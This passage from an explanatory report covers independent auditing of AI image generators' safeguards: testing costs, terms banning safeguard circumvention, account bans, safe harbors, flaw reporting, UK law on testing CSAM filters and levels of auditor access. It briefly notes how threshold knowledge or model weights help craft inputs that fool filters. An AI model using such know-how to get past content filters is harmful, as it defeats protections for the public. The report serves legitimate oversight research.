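DALL·E 3's safeguards sometimes differed between ChatGPT and the API. The examples in OpenAI's system card come only from ChatGPT, so they don't show what an API customer would have received.

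Results can also differ between accounts and languages. The Brennan Center got different responses from ChatGPT's fast and slow settings, and the failures in Kayser-Bril's audit clustered in one language. Results can vary by country because companies have to follow local laws.

Outside testers can more easily check when safeguards change. After finishing the main test in mid-April 2024, Kayser-Bril repeated a random sample of the prompts on 23 April and found no sign of new safeguards. Repeating prompts takes little effort, but it covers only the weeks around the test. Later that year, Stability AI quite suddenly began blocking most election prompts.

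Testing every combination of app, account type, country and language soon becomes impractical. An audit of three apps, with two types of account, in two countries and three languages, would have 36 combinations. With ten prompts and 100 pictures per prompt, that makes 36,000 pictures for a single date. At an assumed price of 4 cents each, they would cost $1,440 through an API. Requesting them by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take 300 hours.

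Testers who follow a service's rules must sometimes work by hand. When Stanford CRFM assessed Midjourney in 2025, it had no public API and its rules prohibited automation. In 2024, Kayser-Bril reached Midjourney through a separate service, ImagineAPI, which added another company's software to the system under test.

Manual audits are often very small. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people with auditing experience for *Vipera*. They most commonly reviewed about ten images at a time, though some had reviewed hundreds at once, in one case by having an AI model label them. Ten images can reveal an extreme stereotype, but if half of them show women, the margin of error on that share is about 31 percentage points.

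### Rules that discourage testing

Anyone who tests a content filter by asking for forbidden pictures is probably breaking the service's rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited attempts to get past safeguards. The companies often said they supported independent research, but they did not clearly state when they allowed it.

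The usual penalty is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at four companies, including OpenAI, and found that Midjourney suspended researchers most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating visual plagiarism, without warning or explanation. The lost fees can reach hundreds of dollars, and bans on a person's credit card and email address make it hard to open a new account. Riccio and colleagues also found Midjourney particularly hard to audit, because repeated flagged prompts could get them banned.

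These risks affect which evidence gets published. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder subjects, or test text instead of more provocative pictures. This report comes from informal conversations among people who did carry out such research, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it is a reason not to treat a lack of published failures as a sign of safety, since researchers may have been unwilling to risk their accounts by looking for them.

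Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments, which they call safe harbors:

- **Legal:** The company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **Technical:** The company tries not to suspend their accounts, and offers an independent appeal if it does.

Someone who wants harmful pictures could claim to be a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. This would also make access depend less on knowing someone at the company. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although the exact scope of that protection remained unclear.

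*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, including those of OpenAI and Google. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and a researcher who found the same flaw in several companies' products often had to fill in several forms.

Most forms had a field for the model's name but no standard field for its version, the app or API used, or the user's location. Developers told the researchers they needed these details to fix problems. Without them, a company may test its API for a flaw that exists only in its app and wrongly conclude that the tester made a mistake.

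The FLARE-AI team built a form that can send one report to several companies and databases at once. The form has six required fields and shows others only when they are relevant. The team has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### When the test itself is a crime

A company's promise not to sue a tester doesn't protect the tester from criminal law. In some countries, deliberately asking a model for child sexual abuse images can be illegal whatever the reason, and so can keeping the results as evidence. Outsiders therefore have almost no way to test one of the most important filters directly.

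Reporting a child abuse image found by accident is also risky, because attaching the image could be an offense. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on such images in its form. Google directed people to a separate process for reporting illegal content. The FLARE-AI form begins with a question about such material and directs anyone reporting it to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a report.

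The UK has tried to make legal testing possible. In a policy paper, the government argued that continuous testing is critical because developers otherwise can't tell when their safeguards fail. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 therefore includes a "technology testing defence". Ministers can use it to let organizations possess generators of child abuse images for purposes such as testing what the models can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers.

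The defense protects testers only once ministers have made regulations and authorized specific people or organizations. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). That summer, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked its new offense on child abuse image generators as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

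The status of that offense doesn't determine the status of the testing defense, and it is unclear whether ministers have since made the regulations. UK law may therefore not yet cover such tests. It is also unclear whether university researchers will qualify, because the government's examples are companies and charities.

### What more access would show

Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. **Black-box** access is what outside testers already have. **Grey-box** access adds some internal information. **White-box** access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the auditor retrain it. **Outside-the-box** access covers information about how the company built and runs the system, such as its training data, code and internal test results.

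For an image service, these levels could include the following:

| Access | Question it could answer | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompts | Did the rewriting add a person's gender or race? | Which filter blocked a request |
| Fixed versions of the whole service | Did the service change between two tests? | Why it behaves as it does |
| Filter logs | Did a filter block the request, or was there a fault? | Whether the filter was right, if the picture is unavailable |
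| Switches for each safeguard | How much does each safeguard change the results? | Where the image model's own bias came from |
| Model weights, training data and code | Did the bias come from the data or a later stage? | How people use the service |

**Rewritten prompts** would be the easiest to provide. OpenAI already returned them through the DALL·E 3 API, and an app could show them under each picture. They would quickly settle the question about Services A and B, provided the displayed text is exactly what the image model received.

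**Fixed versions** would let researchers repeat a test on an unchanged system. The filters and the chat model's instructions would have to stay the same along with the image model, because a company can change them without renaming anything. It would be better for the company to label each result with an identifier for the whole configuration. If two audits with the same identifier disagreed, the auditors could look for the cause in their methods or in chance.

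A short **filter log** could list, for each of a researcher's own requests, the check that stopped it, the score and threshold, and any technical error. With such a log, Kayser-Bril could have sorted the 40 or so missing pictures by cause.

**Switches** that let a researcher turn off one safeguard at a time would be more informative. With rewriting turned off, the share of women would fall from 50% to 10% for Service B but stay at 50% for Service A. In the example of the biased output filter, turning off the filter would reveal the model's true share of 60%. Access would have to be limited to vetted researchers under controlled conditions, since the unfiltered service might produce harmful or illegal pictures. For some tests, the company could return only labels and counts.

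With **full internal access**, an auditor can use a classifier's weights to calculate which small changes to a picture would most effectively fool it, instead of guessing. Retraining a model on a few examples can reveal abilities that its safeguards normally suppress. The auditor could also examine whether the model's internal representation of "a doctor" is already biased towards men, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting these representations are still imperfect.

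An auditor with access to the training data could check whether filtering had removed more pictures of women than of men. Researchers examining widely used public datasets have found child abuse material that the creators had overlooked. Outsiders can't check a private dataset in the same way.

Even so, deeper access can't replace tests of the finished service. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, because it provides evidence of how a system behaves in practice. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than stronger access. An auditor who studied only Google's Imagen 2 model might have missed the overcorrection that users saw in Gemini. To explain why a service behaves as it does, an auditor needs both the finished pictures and some information about how the service made them.

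### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have a good reason to hide some details of their filters. Someone who knows a classifier's threshold, or which check rejected a prompt, can adjust the next attempt more efficiently. This is a strong argument against showing every user a live score, a weaker one against giving vetted researchers the same information after a delay, and a still weaker one against publishing overall error rates.

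Privacy matters most for records of real requests, which can contain personal stories and uploaded photographs. But researchers don't need other people's data to learn why a service blocked their own prompts. A company could help outsiders learn how often filters fail in ordinary use by publishing totals for each category, or by letting auditors analyze the records on its own computers and take away only the results.

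Trade secrets are a more serious concern with full access, because a leak could let competitors or criminals copy the model. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this risk:

1. **Technical:** Auditors write tests using a mock version of the model, and the company runs them on the real one. The weights never leave its servers.
2. **Physical:** Auditors work at the company's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in a similar way.
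3. **Legal:** Auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow professional standards, as financial auditors do.

These measures would make leaks less likely but not impossible. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use some combinations of test results to reconstruct a model's weights. They also acknowledge that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem. They add that companies already trust these secrets to employees whom competitors regularly try to hire.

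Google took a different position when lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is doubtful for image generators because, in the example of Services A and B, reading the code would immediately reveal the rewriting step, while even 10,000 pictures might not.

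### Legal duties to disclose or allow inspection

The EU now has the strongest powers to inspect these systems. According to Luna and colleagues, image generators count as general-purpose AI under the AI Act. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

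The Commission, as regulator, could use these powers to investigate whether a filter or a rewriting step caused a particular result, but they give independent researchers no right to do the same. It is also unclear how much of an evaluation the public would see. Luna and colleagues add that the Act classifies risk by how people use a system, so a single inspection of the model would not cover every use.

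The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This might help someone investigate Grok's pictures on X, because X is such a platform. It is less clear whether researchers could use the Act to request the filter logs of a separate image app.

Without legal duties to disclose, companies have recently shared less information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about their practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the drop may reflect stricter questions and a different group of companies. But only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM.

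The index in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) contains little about image generators. The models assessed included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3, all best known as language models. Midjourney V7 was the only dedicated image generator, so the other companies' scores don't show how open they are about their image services.

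Some of Midjourney's 14 points had little to do with openness about safety. The company earned one for disclosing that it had no public API, and another because a question about the numerical precision of the model's weights didn't apply to a company with neither an API nor downloadable weights. Stanford CRFM found no information from Midjourney about which risks it had considered, how well its safeguards worked, whether outsiders had tested the model before release, or whether it would take legal action against researchers acting in good faith.
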